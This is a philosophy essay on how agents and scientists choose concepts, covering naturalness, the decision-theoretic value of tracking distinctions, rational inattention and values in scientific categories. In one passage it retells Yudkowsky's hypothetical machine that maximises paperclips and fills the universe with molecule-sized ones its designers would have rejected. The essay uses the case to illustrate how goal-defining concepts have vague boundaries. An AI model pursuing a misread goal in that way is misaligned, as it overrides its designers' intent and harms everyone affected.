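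Michael Titelbaum argues in *Not Enough There There* that evidence alone does not contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others, on any account of how to reason from it. He also argues that distinguishing natural from nonnatural properties doesn't help. One difficulty is that the reasoner would still have to find out which properties are natural.

### Why anyone should care about naturalness

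In *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018), Shamik Dasgupta asked why, if some properties really are more natural than others, it should be better to think in terms of the more natural ones. He calls this the problem of missing value. *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) points out that Lewis and Sider make a normative claim when they hold that natural properties ought to feature in our theories, and that a fact about the structure of the world doesn't obviously support such a claim. Lewis joked that nobody gets mighty biceps just by being called "Armstrong", and Dasgupta thinks that calling a property "natural" likewise does nothing to make it worth caring about.

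Dasgupta constructs rivals to the natural properties, called "shmatural" properties, which stand to the natural ones as grue stands to green. A realist may say that science should look for simple laws in natural terms, and that this is part of what "should" means. Dasgupta replies that there are many relations the word could pick out. Other people could use "should" for a relation that scientists bear to simple generalisations in shmatural terms, and they would be doing exactly what they should in their sense of the word.

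Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, agrees that realists need naturalness to have objective value, and he doesn't think they can simply reply that Dasgupta has changed the subject. He compares that reply to P. F. Strawson's defence of induction, which holds that trusting induction is part of what we mean by "reasonable". A society that grew more confident with each black raven it saw that the next would not be black could say the same about its own use of the word. If that is all we can say for our way of reasoning, it no longer looks objectively better than theirs.

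Sider's answer depends on what makes a claim objective. He thinks we should compare the sentence's meaning with others it could easily have had. Suppose a bar sells a sour apple drink in a V-shaped glass as a martini. This may be correct English, but a stricter use of "martini" would have served speakers the same purpose, and the strict meaning is no less natural than the loose one. So whether the drink is a martini isn't an objective matter. Suppose instead that there is a single atom of lithium on Mars. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium other than that atom. Sider thinks the sentence is no less objective for this, because that meaning is so much less natural than the real one.

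Sider applies the same test to "Scientists ought to aim for laws". If the correct account of this "ought" refers to natural properties, then Dasgupta's rival meaning refers to shmatural ones. That makes the rival meaning much less natural, so it doesn't threaten the claim's objectivity. Sider admits that he doesn't have a worked-out account of epistemic obligation, but he sketches one on which we ought to look for simple laws in natural terms because many such laws hold in our world.

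Dasgupta can object that this appeals to naturalness to defend naturalness. Sider accepts that the appeal might not convince Dasgupta, or even someone undecided. He thinks realists need only a position that is plausible by their own standards and lets them reasonably resist the argument, much as one can go on believing in the external world without converting a sceptic. That seems fair as a defence of realism, but it gives a speaker of "grue" no reason she would recognise for changing her concepts.

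Dasgupta suggests going back to a view like Goodman's, on which the world is "a structureless mess onto which we project our own categorizations". But his question applies to that view too. If "green" is better only because our ancestors kept using it, one may ask why their habits should bind anyone. Goodman's followers can reply that they never promised an objective standard, which makes their position easier to defend. But until the guests fall ill, they also can't say that the cook who reasons with "poisafe" has made any mistake beyond departing from local custom.

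### Too many joints

John Dupré, who doubted that anyone could show either side to be wrong about whether whales are fish, thinks the world has a great many joints. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993) he defends what he calls promiscuous realism, the view that there are many ways of sorting things into kinds, all equally real, and that which of them we should use depends on what we want to know or do. A cook who groups fungi by flavour and a biologist who groups them by descent are both responding to real differences.

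Pérez Carballo takes an example from Laura Franklin-Hall about chemistry. Chemists classify atoms by atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus, partly because they want to explain how substances change into one another. Someone more interested in how materials behave in a centrifuge would have reason to classify atoms by weight. Two uranium atoms can have the same number of protons but different weights, so they belong together on the first scheme and apart on the second, though neither scheme resembles "grue".

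Realists can accept all this and still say that the world limits which concepts are candidates. Atomic number and atomic weight both qualify, but "atomic number for samples tested before t and atomic weight for the rest" does not. This constraint rules out far more concepts than it allows, but the world doesn't settle which of the remaining ones an agent should choose. By Sider's own test, if the two schemes are equally natural and either could serve as the meaning of "element", then it isn't an objective matter whether the two uranium atoms belong to the same element.

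Pérez Carballo argues that the more natural of two concepts is not always better for knowledge, which would stop a realist from using naturalness to rank the shortlist as well. If a property is more natural when its definition in terms of physics is shorter, then "pain in carbon-based creatures" should be a better concept than "pain", because pain could occur in many sorts of creature and its definition has to list them all. Yet "pain" is surely the better concept. Hardness raises a different problem. Engineers may test a piece of steel by pressing a steel ball into it or by trying to wear it away, and these tests can disagree about which of two steels is harder. There may therefore be no single property of hardness to rank, although the concept is plainly useful. Pérez Carballo doesn't regard such arguments as decisive, and says that he has no complete theory to replace the one he attacks.

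### Scoring concepts without joints

Pérez Carballo had made a more constructive proposal in an earlier paper, *Good Questions* (2018). There he evaluates questions, which he treats as partitions, so one can read his proposal as a way of evaluating distinctions. He borrows Good's method, but here the gain the agent expects from an answer is better beliefs, which in the simplest version means more accurate ones.

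Suppose a coin is either fair or 80 per cent biased towards tails, and an agent can ask either whether it is biased or whether the first toss will land heads. If she gives the bias a probability of 0.5, she expects to gain 0.11 in accuracy from asking about the bias and 0.086 from asking about the toss. If she gives it a probability of only 0.1, the figures are 0.04 and 0.105, so she should ask about the toss. Which question is better doesn't depend on her practical goals, but it does depend on her probabilities as well as on the world. Two agents looking at the same coin can therefore have good reason to ask different questions.

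If only accuracy counted, the cook would, oddly, do better to track whether a mushroom yields dye than whether it is poisonous. Suppose that three mushrooms in ten yield dye. Her expected squared error is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 about whether a mushroom yields dye, against 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 about whether it is poisonous. Learning the answer to either question would remove all of the error on that question, so she would gain more than twice as much accuracy from learning about dye.

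Pérez Carballo thinks that even someone who only wants to understand things should care about more than accuracy. In another of his examples, a coin that may be biased towards heads lands heads four times out of five. The agent now gives a probability of about 0.7 to the coin being biased, and the same probability to its having been minted five days ago. She expects the same gain in accuracy from answering either question. Still, the question about bias seems better, because a bias would explain the four heads and the date of minting would not. He therefore gives accuracy about a proposition more weight the more the proposition would help to explain some chosen fact. Roughly, he counts an explanation as good if it makes the fact stable, meaning that the fact would still have occurred if the circumstances had been a little different.

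Somebody has to choose which fact to explain. *Conceptual Evaluation* compares a raffle in which three strangers win the three prizes with one in which three sisters do. The second result needs explaining in a way the first does not, and on most accounts this depends partly on what we already know and expect. The paper leaves open whether there are objective facts about what needs explaining or whether it varies from agent to agent. If it varies, an agent's interests can affect its score after all, even if they are only interests in understanding.

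Jennifer Carr raises a further problem for an agent who wants to choose concepts by their expected epistemic value. To calculate what she would gain from a new concept, the agent has to consider the beliefs she might form with it, and she can't do that if those beliefs distinguish possibilities she can't yet tell apart. The dyer could work out what he would learn by tracking poison because he knows what "poisonous" means, but someone who had never come across the idea couldn't begin the calculation.

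## How goals select concepts when tracking is costly

Decision theorists value a distinction by how much it raises the payoff an agent can expect from its decisions. On this approach, the agent should track the distinction if that gain is greater than the loss from tracking it. A cook who cared only about accuracy could do better to track dye than poison, even though the poison could harm the guests.

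### What a distinction is worth

Suppose that half the mushrooms in the wood are poisonous and that half yield dye, independently of whether they are poisonous. Each gatherer either uses a mushroom or throws it away, and gets 0 for throwing it away. The cook gets 4 for serving a safe mushroom and −12 for serving a poisonous one. The poisoner gets 4 for serving a poisonous mushroom and −12 for serving a safe one, because a guest who survives may become suspicious. The dyer gets 4 for using a mushroom that yields dye and −2 for using one that doesn't, because it takes up room in his vat.

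If the cook tracks nothing, she expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 12 = −4 from serving a mushroom, so she throws them all away and gets 0. If she tracks poison, she serves the safe half and averages 0.5 × 4 = 2 per mushroom, so the distinction is worth 2 to her. Tracking dye is worth nothing to her, because half the mushrooms in each group would still be poisonous and she would still throw them all away. The poisoner's sums are the same with "safe" and "poisonous" swapped. The dyer expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 from using whatever he picks, and 0.5 × 4 = 2 if he can leave out the plain ones. The dye distinction is worth 1 to him, and the poison distinction is worth nothing.

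The last three columns give each gatherer's net gain from tracking the more useful distinction, depending on what it costs to track.

| | Worth of tracking poison | Worth of tracking dye | Net gain, cost 0 | Net gain, cost 0.5 | Net gain, cost 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Poisoner | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Dyer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

When tracking is free, all three can track both distinctions and lose nothing, as Good's theorem implies. At a cost of 0.5, each should track exactly one. At 1.5, the dyer should stop tracking and use every mushroom he finds. He still wants dye as much as before, so not tracking a difference doesn't show that a person doesn't care about it. If a rise in the price of dyed cloth doubled his payoffs, the distinction would be worth 2 and he should track it again.

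Someone who knew only what each gatherer tracks could tell the cook from the dyer, but not the cook from the poisoner. The distinction an agent tracks shows which facts matter to the agent's goals, but in this example it doesn't show whether the agent wants to avoid poison or use it.

### Blackwell's result

The statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem in 1951 that helps show when one partition is better than another whatever the agent wants. Applied to partitions, and leaving costs aside, it implies that one partition is at least as good as another for every decision problem only if it refines the other.

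Refinement is enough because, as before, the agent can ignore the extra detail. It is also necessary. Suppose the first partition doesn't refine the second. Then some group K in the first contains cases from two different groups in the second. Let C be one of those two groups, and suppose the agent can accept or decline a bet that pays 1 if the case is in C and loses 1 if it isn't. With the second partition, the agent always knows whether the case is in C, so it can accept only when it will win. With the first, it can't tell which cases in K are in C, so it must either decline and miss some wins or accept and take some losses. If every case has nonzero probability, the agent's expected payoff is therefore lower with the first partition.

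Neither the cook's partition nor the dyer's refines the other, so neither can be better for everyone. The proof also shows that every distinction is useful to some possible agent. For example, "picked on a Tuesday" is worth tracking for someone who has bet on it. A particular agent therefore has no reason to track a concept just because it would be useful to somebody.

Blackwell's full theorem also covers noisy reports. Green and Stokey (1978) explain in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons* that one source is more informative than a second exactly when a user of the first could imitate the second by randomly scrambling the first's reports. This ranking doesn't depend on how probable the agent initially thought each state was, provided it ruled none out.

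Green and Stokey add the caveat that when payoffs depend only on some separate fact, one partition can be more informative than another about that fact without being finer. Suppose the only fact about a mushroom that could affect anyone's payoff were whether it is poisonous. The cook's partition would then be at least as good as the dyer's for every decision anyone could face, even though it wouldn't refine the dyer's. So whether one of two partitions is better for everyone depends partly on which differences people can care about.

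### Choosing which mistakes to make

So far, the gatherers could track a distinction only perfectly or not at all, but people can also look more or less closely. In *Rational Inattention*, Christopher Sims (2006) treats an economic agent as a communication channel with limited capacity, so even free information takes up some of the agent's attention. He considers it central that the agent chooses both the nature and the amount of its uncertainty, and that its objective determines this choice.

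One of his examples is a person who has to decide how much to spend now without knowing exactly how much money she has. If extra spending matters less to her the more she already spends, she wants to spend about half her money now, so she has to track her total wealth. An impatient person who values every unit equally wants to spend it all now, so she tracks her wealth only as far as it helps her know how much she can spend before the money runs out.

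Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in a review also titled *Rational Inattention*, conclude that such an agent wastes attention if it distinguishes between two signals that would lead it to the same action. At the optimum, it therefore receives one signal for each action it might take. For example, a shop that could charge any price may do best to alternate between a regular price and a sale price. It then has no reason to distinguish between market conditions in which it would charge the same price.

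Attention is usually measured in bits. Suppose each bit the cook uses lowers her payoff by about 2.8. Knowing exactly whether a mushroom is poisonous takes one bit and is worth only 2 to her, so tracking the exact distinction would be a mistake, but she can still do better than ignoring it. According to the formula that Maćkowiak and colleagues present, she should use about 0.23 bits per mushroom. She will then serve 46 per cent of the safe mushrooms and 1.5 per cent of the poisonous ones, for a gain of 0.17 per mushroom after subtracting for the attention she uses. She throws away more than half of the safe mushrooms because this lets her serve hardly any poisonous ones with the least attention.

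The poisoner does the reverse. He gathers the same amount of information and uses 46 per cent of the poisonous mushrooms and 1.5 per cent of the safe ones. Both attend to the same property, but they no longer sort mushrooms into the same groups. The cook could use the poisoner's field guide when it was exact, but his rough sorting is useless to her because 36 per cent of the mushrooms he leaves behind are poisonous, and she should serve one only if the chance of poison is below 25 per cent.

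The earlier lesson therefore needs a qualification. Agents with opposed goals can share an exact distinction if they have the resources to track it. If they can track only a rough one, their goals affect which errors they will accept. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) gives a condition for when one agent values every source of information more than another does, whatever either believes beforehand. By this condition, neither the cook nor the poisoner values all information more than the other. The cook values a test that reliably picks out some safe mushrooms more than the poisoner does, and he values one that reliably picks out some poisonous ones more than she does.

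Bits are a doubtful measure of how demanding a distinction is to track, as Kipper and colleagues' chess example showed. Sims adds that treating a company's investigations as bits drawn from a limited capacity doesn't help, since approving a clinical trial and stepping outside to check for rain may each yield one bit. The theory is also only a claim that people act as if they had found the best way to use their attention. Finding it would itself take attention, so in practice much of the selection has to happen through habit, teaching or trial and error, as it does in simulations of signalling games.

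### When data are scarce

An agent can have reason to use coarse concepts even if finer ones take no effort. Mohlin (2014), in *Optimal categorization*, studies someone who sees one feature of an object and has to predict another. She assigns the object to a category and predicts the average of the past cases in that category. She averages over things that differ if her categories are too broad, and relies on a few cases that may be unusual if they are too narrow.

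Suppose two varieties of mushroom yield 4 and 6 grams of dye on average, with a standard deviation of 3 grams within each variety. The dyer has measured two mushrooms of each. If he keeps the varieties apart, the expected squared error in his estimate of each average is 9/2 = 4.5. If he lumps them together, the shared average is 1 gram off for each variety, but he estimates it from four measurements instead of two, so the expected squared error is 1 + 9/4 = 3.25. After ten measurements of each variety, the errors are 0.9 and 1.45, so he should separate them, even though the difference between the varieties has not changed.

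According to Mohlin, the best category is larger when the feature to be predicted varies a lot among similar objects. It is smaller when the feature's average changes quickly from one sort of object to the next, when there are more past cases, and when objects of that sort are common. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the theorem concerns an agent that already has a probability for everything, while Mohlin's subject must predict from past cases alone.

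The goal here is only prediction, but somebody must still choose what to predict, and Davis also allowed values to influence that choice. Other accounts try to make the choice as general as possible. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes an influential model of human categorisation, which assumes that people learn the categories that minimise their error in predicting an object's features. That makes sense for someone who doesn't yet know which feature will matter. Cost alone can also constrain the form of concepts. *The optimality of coarse categories in decision-making and information storage* (2016) considers an agent that has no preferences and decides by criteria that are costly to create. Under mild conditions, this agent should use criteria with only two categories each.

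Daskalova and Vriend argue in *Categorization and Coordination* that the wish to coordinate with others gives people a further reason to use coarse categories. In *Categorization in Games*, Jehiel and Mohlin (2025) apply the trade-off to players who must predict what their opponents will do. Players have little or no data on situations that rarely arise, so they have to group some of these together according to how similar they seem. Jehiel and Mohlin take these impressions of similarity as given and attribute them to culture and psychology. So even in this model, the agent's goals and data alone don't determine its categories.

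### What a planner may leave out

The cook's problem was simple because each mushroom called for one decision. An agent that plans ahead needs a model of what will happen after it acts, and that model could include many more details. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact condition for leaving some of them out. In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns to act so as to collect reward.

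A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To plan, the agent also uses functions that assign a number to each state, typically an estimate of how much reward it can expect from there on. Given a policy π and such a function v, the agent updates its estimate for a state s by calculating

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

Here A is the action the policy selects, r is the expected reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A model supplies the reward and the probabilities of the next states. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result with both models for every policy and every function in those sets.

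Suppose the rewards are known and, under the true model, the next mushroom is equally likely to be any of the four kinds. Under a false model, it is certain to yield dye and has an even chance of being poisonous. Let the cook's function be 4 for a safe mushroom and 0 for a poisonous one. Its average is 2 under both models, so they are equivalent for her. The false model gives the wrong probability of dye, which goes further than merging mushrooms that have dye with those that don't, but the mistake never harms her.

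The poisoner's function is 0 for a safe mushroom and 4 for a poisonous one, and its average is also 2 under both models. The averages match because his function is always 4 minus hers. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding a function excludes no further models if it is a linear combination of functions that the models already have to get right, and every model gets a constant such as 4 right because its probabilities add up to 1. So a model that is good enough for the cook is also good enough for the poisoner. The dyer's function, which is 4 for a mushroom with dye and 0 for one without, averages 2 under the true model and 4 under the false one, so once he joins them, they can no longer use the false model.

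Adding policies or functions can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it. Grimm and colleagues also bound the number of dimensions along which the remaining models can vary. With four states and two actions, a model of what happens next has 24 free probabilities, three for each pair of a state and an action. If the policies cover both actions, two independent functions leave at most 16 dimensions, three leave at most 8, and four leave none. If a model has to work for every policy and function, only the true model is acceptable.

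This partly reconciles the view that goals select concepts with the view that the world does. An agent with one narrow task can ignore most of the world's structure, or even get it wrong. The more tasks it has, the less it can ignore or get wrong, and an agent that had to be ready for any task would need a complete model. A limited agent can't have a complete model of anything as complicated as a wood, so it still has to choose which concepts to track.

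Grimm and colleagues also compared two ways of learning a model with limited capacity: fitting the observed changes from state to state as closely as possible, and making the agent's updates accurate. They tested both on standard small problems, such as finding a way through four rooms and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Agents that planned with the second kind of model generally collected more reward, and in the four-rooms problem and a simple catching game the advantage was largest when the models were most restricted. A model fitted to represent everything may use up its capacity on details that don't affect the task. The experiments didn't test what happens when the task later changes to one that depends on something the model left out.

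### Serving a goal and restating it

All these calculations take the agent's payoffs as given. The cook's table has one entry for poisonous mushrooms, which assumes we already know what counts as poisonous and how bad it is. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked where such boundaries come from. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves enough to keep the body breathing in a hospital. People call the second fatal and the first merely dangerous. Both destroy an organ, so we don't need the distinction to make predictions in general. According to Yudkowsky, we draw it because we care much more about the brain than about a kidney.

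Whether a distinction is useful also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the cook gets −12 for serving the kidney poison and −100 for serving the brain poison. These payoffs differ more than those for the kidney poison and a safe mushroom. But if she can only serve a mushroom or throw it away, she will throw both poisonous kinds away, so telling them apart is worth nothing to her. If two guests have already eaten, one of each, and she has a single dose of an antidote that works on both poisons, she needs to tell the poisons apart to decide which guest should get it.

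Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of the person drawing it. The boundary of "poison" helps people get what they want, but in some of his other examples, such as "true happiness", the boundary also specifies all or part of what they want. He thinks someone who asks whether permanent electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre would be "true happiness" is really asking whether that kind of happiness is valuable.

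One way to tell the two sorts of boundary apart is to ask whether someone who didn't share the goal could settle a disputed case by experiment. The poisoner and the cook can test equally well whether a mushroom stops the heart. But the poisoner can't test whether the electrodes provide true happiness unless someone first tells him what they will count as true happiness. The boundary of "fatal" is mostly of the first sort, but in some cases it is of the second. When a patient breathes but will never wake, the family may disagree about whether the person has died, even though doctors can describe the damage exactly.

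The same word can be of one sort for one agent and of the other sort for another. People want paperclips for holding papers together, so they can test an odd piece of bent wire by trying it on some paper. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its designers train it on examples of paperclips and of other things, such as staples, and it learns to sort them correctly. It then fills the universe with molecule-sized paperclips, which the designers would have rejected if they had thought of them. The machine can't settle whether these count as paperclips by trying them on paper, because its goal isn't about usefulness.

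A commenter added that we can usually leave a concept's boundary vague where nothing around us falls near it. Two people who mean slightly different things by "paperclip" still pick out the same objects in the desk drawer. Leaving the boundary vague stops being safe when the concept defines a goal, because an agent pursuing that goal may produce the borderline cases.

Calculations like the cook's can select boundaries that serve a goal, but not ones that restate it. To calculate the value of tracking "true happiness", one would have to assign a payoff to the electrodes, which already requires deciding how much they count for. The calculation can still help to choose an easily tracked indicator, such as how often people say they are happy, as long as nobody equates happiness with what the indicator measures. Yudkowsky thinks that people draw and redraw such boundaries by moral argument rather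 than arbitrarily, and that doing so both clarifies and changes what they value.

### Practical weight and moral weight

Where these calculations apply, they give the choice of concepts practical weight. If the cook has room for only one distinction and tracks dye, she loses 2 per mushroom compared with tracking poison, which takes the same effort. The figure depends on what she wants, but someone with different goals, such as the poisoner, could check it as easily as her friends could.

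Moral weight follows less directly. A thermostat that registers only whether a room is above or below 19 degrees makes a distinction that suits its purpose, and nobody holds it responsible for the choice. On this account, we can morally criticise a choice of concept only if we can criticise the goal behind it, as we can the poisoner's.

Suppose the dyer gives his leftover mushrooms to a neighbour without knowing which are poisonous. The poison distinction is worth nothing to him only because his payoffs leave out her safety. If he gave the neighbour's meals the same payoffs that the cook gives her own guests' meals, the distinction would be worth 2 for each leftover mushroom. So criticising him for not tracking poison is partly criticising him for leaving out her safety. If he does care about her and tracks only dye out of carelessness, he has also failed by his own standards.

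Fryer and Jackson (2008), in *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, describe a harder case. In their model, people who sort their experiences optimally tend to lump together the types they meet least often. An employer may therefore predict less accurately how well members of a minority will do the job, and turn down good applicants without disliking the group. One could say that he should count the applicants' losses as well as his own, and that finer categories might then be worth the trouble. An employer who counts everyone's losses equally and uses the best categories he can manage does nothing wrong by this standard, but because he has limited attention and few past cases to learn from, he may still put a good applicant in the wrong group.

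## Values in the choice of scientific categories

Many philosophers of science think that moral, political and social values influence which categories scientists use, and some conclude that science can't be value-free. Scientists sort things for other people as well as themselves, unlike an employer who sorts applicants into rough types for his own use. Scientific categories end up in laws, medical guidelines and other scientists' data.

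### Two threats to the value-free ideal

The value-free ideal excludes non-epistemic values only from the justification of scientific claims, the step from evidence to conclusion. A government may still fund work on malaria because malaria kills people, and an ethics committee may still forbid an experiment. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, give three reasons for the ideal. Values can lead scientists to false conclusions, as when Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendelian genetics because he thought a rival theory fitted Soviet principles better. In a democracy, policy should reflect citizens' values rather than those of a few experts. And people may trust science more if they think it is value-free, though Menon and Stegenga admit that this depends on the society.

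The best-known objection to the ideal concerns the consequences of error and goes back to a 1953 paper by Richard Rudner. Evidence rarely makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Heather Douglas extended this argument, known as the argument from inductive risk, to earlier steps in research, such as deciding whether a doubtful lesion in a rat's liver counts as cancer. A common reply is that scientists can state how probable the hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. Gerhard Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, adds that they should explain what the probability means for a decision. For an earthquake with a 5 per cent chance of happening, they can advise residents to leave home if being caught in it would be more than 20 times as bad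 as evacuating. Rudner had already objected that anyone who states a probability has accepted a hypothesis about that probability, but Schurz thinks this further uncertainty soon stops making any practical difference.

The choice of categories raises a separate problem, which would remain even if all the facts were known. Biologists might know the genes, ancestry and mating habits of every tiger alive and still have to decide whether to count one species or two.

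### Ludwig's argument

David Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, builds an argument against the ideal on cases like this. By an ontological choice he means a choice between different accounts of something such as species, memory or depression, where each account commits the scientist to a different stock of things. He argues as follows:

1. The truth of scientific statements depends on ontological choices.
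2. Ontological choices depend on non-epistemic values.
3. Therefore, the truth of scientific statements depends on non-epistemic values.
4. If it does, we should reject the value-free ideal.
5. Therefore, we should reject the value-free ideal.

Ludwig usually says that this holds for many statements, and that the choices often depend on values. He doesn't mean that it holds for every statement.

To support the first premise, he supposes that the San Diego Zoo has Bengal tigers and Sumatran tigers, and asks whether it has two tiger species. The biological species concept, which Ernst Mayr championed, puts two populations in the same species if they can produce fertile offspring of both sexes. Bengal and Sumatran tigers can, so by this definition the zoo has one species. The phylogenetic species concept defines a species as the smallest cluster of organisms that biologists can tell apart and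 that has its own pattern of ancestry and descent. Bengal and Sumatran tigers form different clusters, so by this definition the zoo has two species. Biologists can't settle which count is right just by looking at the tigers.

The same problem affects counts of extinctions. Another of Ludwig's examples is the statement that at least forty species of orchid became extinct in Indonesia during the twentieth century. Suppose botanists agree about every plant, and agree that 45 recognisable forms have disappeared. The statement is true if each form counts as a species, but false if a broader species concept groups the 45 forms into 30 species.

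Someone who believed that nature contains exactly one correct set of species would reject this premise. Ludwig thinks few philosophers hold such a view about biology or psychology, even among those who hold it about physics. Like Dupré, he thinks several classifications can each pick out real groups, so he does not have to say that species are mere conventions. Biologists who study which animals interbreed find different clusters from those who study which animals share an ecological niche, though the clusters partly overlap.

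The second premise needs more defence, because biologists seem to choose between species concepts on epistemic grounds. The biological species concept allowed them to distinguish two species of *Anopheles* mosquito that look alike, which helped explain the distribution of malaria in Europe. Biologists who classified mosquitoes by their form alone could not have given that explanation. But the concept doesn't help biologists study organisms that reproduce asexually, since these don't interbreed. A defender of the ideal can say that biologists use whichever concept best explains what they are studying, and that explanatory power is an epistemic value.

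Ludwig answers with the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that judgements about which scientific questions are significant depend partly on what a society cares about. Ward, who also draws on Kitcher, compares a project to count the ants in her backyard with one to find out which mutations affect the shape of the coronavirus's spike protein. Both would add to human knowledge, but the second is more worth funding for practical and moral reasons. Ludwig applies the same argument to distinctions. Biologists treat the mosquito case as a triumph for Mayr's concept because people care about malaria. If the concept had separated two harmless species of gnat, few people would have considered it much of a success.

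Kitcher's point explains how values can affect the weight we give to different explanatory successes. But a biologist who does not care about malaria can still confirm that the mosquitoes form two breeding populations, and Weber would probably say that those who do care have only found the distinction value-relevant.

Ludwig also describes cases in which values bear more directly on the choice of concept. Phylogenetic species concepts often produce many more species than the alternatives, and some biologists have complained that the new species make conservation needlessly burdensome, an objection unrelated to what the concepts explain.

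His most striking case is the Alabama sturgeon, a critically endangered fish found only in a small part of the lower Alabama River. Recognising it as a distinct species would put it on the Endangered Species List and lead to conservation measures, which an industrial group along the river strongly opposed. A long political, scientific and legal struggle followed, and ended only when a lawsuit in 2000 secured protection for the fish.

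The sturgeon case shows that much can depend on a classification, and that people may want a particular answer for reasons unrelated to biology. It doesn't show that an industry's profits, or the survival of a fish, can be a *good* reason for preferring one species concept to another. Ludwig argues separately for allowing such reasons. Philosophers usually give epistemic values priority because they help us reach the truth. But if several ontologies are equally correct, truth doesn't favour any of them, and Ludwig sees no other ground for putting epistemic values first. A defender of the ideal could answer that science aims at understanding as well as truth, and that one correct ontology may help us understand more than another, though Kitcher would then ask what we want to understand.

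### When a statement names its concept

A developer who wants fewer protected species and a conservationist who wants more can both check the statement "By the phylogenetic criterion, the zoo has two tiger species", and neither can make it false by changing what she values. The statement is also consistent with "By the biological criterion, the zoo has one." So values may affect what someone means by "The zoo has two tiger species", but once we know what she means, whether it is true depends only on the tigers.

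On a mild day, the statement "It is over 30 degrees outside" is true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. Which scale a country uses depends on its history and politics, so by Ludwig's reasoning the truth of the statement also depends on politics. Nobody takes this as a reason to give up on value-free meteorology. Ludwig could correctly object that temperature scales are interchangeable, whereas biologists can explain things with one species concept that they can't explain with another. But this difference affects which statements are worth making, not whether they are true.

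Menon and Stegenga define the value-free ideal in terms of what they call bifurcation points, where people with the same evidence but different values would reach incompatible conclusions. They think science should aim to eliminate these points. One of their examples is poverty. Suppose one economist calls people poor if they can't afford a fixed bundle of goods, and another calls them poor if they have less than 60 per cent of the median income. If everyone's real income doubles, the first will report that poverty has fallen and the second that it hasn't changed. According to Menon and Stegenga, this need not be a bifurcation point, even if the economists' politics led them to choose different measures. The economists don't contradict each other if they treat absolute and relative poverty as distinct concepts, but they do if both claim to be measuring the one thing that "poverty" stands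 for.

Schurz makes a similar point about the choice of methods. He accepts that values influence which questions scientists ask, but he thinks that a precise question "screens off" those values from the research that follows. The term comes from the theory of causation, where it means that once we know an effect's direct cause, learning about a more distant cause doesn't change how probable the effect is. A drug company may ask which antidepressants work best because it wants to sell them. But once the researchers have said exactly what "work best" means, the best way of finding out is the same whoever is paying, and they may find that none of the drugs works very well.

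Ludwig anticipated this sort of reply. He agrees that scientists can often state their results conditionally and leave an ontological question open, but he denies that they always can. His main example is research on domestic violence, where researchers must decide whether violence has to be physical, whether it has to be illegitimate by definition, and who counts as an intimate partner. Later researchers criticised much of the early work for taking white, middle-class, heterosexual families as its model.

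Ludwig argues that nobody could state a result relative to every possible definition of domestic violence, since there are far too many. He adds that each definition would use other terms, such as "physical abuse", which people can understand in different ways and which would need their own definitions. This regress seems less serious than he suggests. People who disagree about what domestic violence is may still agree that one person hit another, and a definition can stop at terms they all apply in the same way. Menon and Stegenga make much the same point about pathologists who disagree over how toxic a chemical was to rats. The pathologists would probably all accept some plainer description of the slides.

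His other, more practical argument is that researchers can't design a study until they have decided what to look for. Suppose interviewers record every act, who did it and to whom. Later researchers can then calculate the rate of domestic violence under several definitions by merging finer groups into coarser ones, but they can't recover distinctions that nobody recorded. If the interviewers asked only wives about their husbands, researchers can't calculate a rate for same-sex couples, however carefully they word their findings. The published figure for wives may be accurate, and its truth may not depend on anyone's values, but the choice of concept has determined which other facts anyone can learn from the study.

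Schurz can reply that the researchers made this choice when they framed their question, a stage to which the ideal never applied. He divides research into the origination of questions, the justification of answers and the application of results, and he asks for neutrality only in the justification. This protects the ideal from Ludwig's argument, but it also means that a study can fully satisfy the ideal and still be bad because the researchers left out most of the people they should have asked about.

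### Well-being and obesity

The problem is harder to solve by naming a concept when the word itself sets a standard. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical generalisation a "mixed claim" when it is about something whose definition relies on a normative standard. Her examples include well-being, health and freedom.

Suppose researchers ask thousands of people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, find that those with long commutes give lower ratings, and conclude that long commutes reduce well-being. They have treated well-being as nothing more than life satisfaction. A man who has lost touch with his friends and gradually lowered his expectations might rate his life an 8. By their definition, he is doing well. Someone who thinks friendship is part of a good life would disagree, and more information about how satisfied he is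 would not settle the matter.

In *Value-Added Science*, an article for the London School of Economics, Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from inductive risk and from cases in which the facts don't settle which theory is right. Researchers could have perfect figures and still be wrong about well-being because they were wrong about what is good for people. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova points out that scientists who left such questions to philosophers and simply looked for generalisations would still have to decide which of people's subjective evaluations matter.

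Schurz would divide the claim that long commutes reduce well-being into an empirical claim and a value judgement. Like Nagel on cruelty, he thinks one can always separate what a word describes from the value judgement it expresses. Scientists can then test whether long commutes reduce life satisfaction, and anyone who thinks life satisfaction is what makes a life go well can conclude that long commutes reduce well-being.

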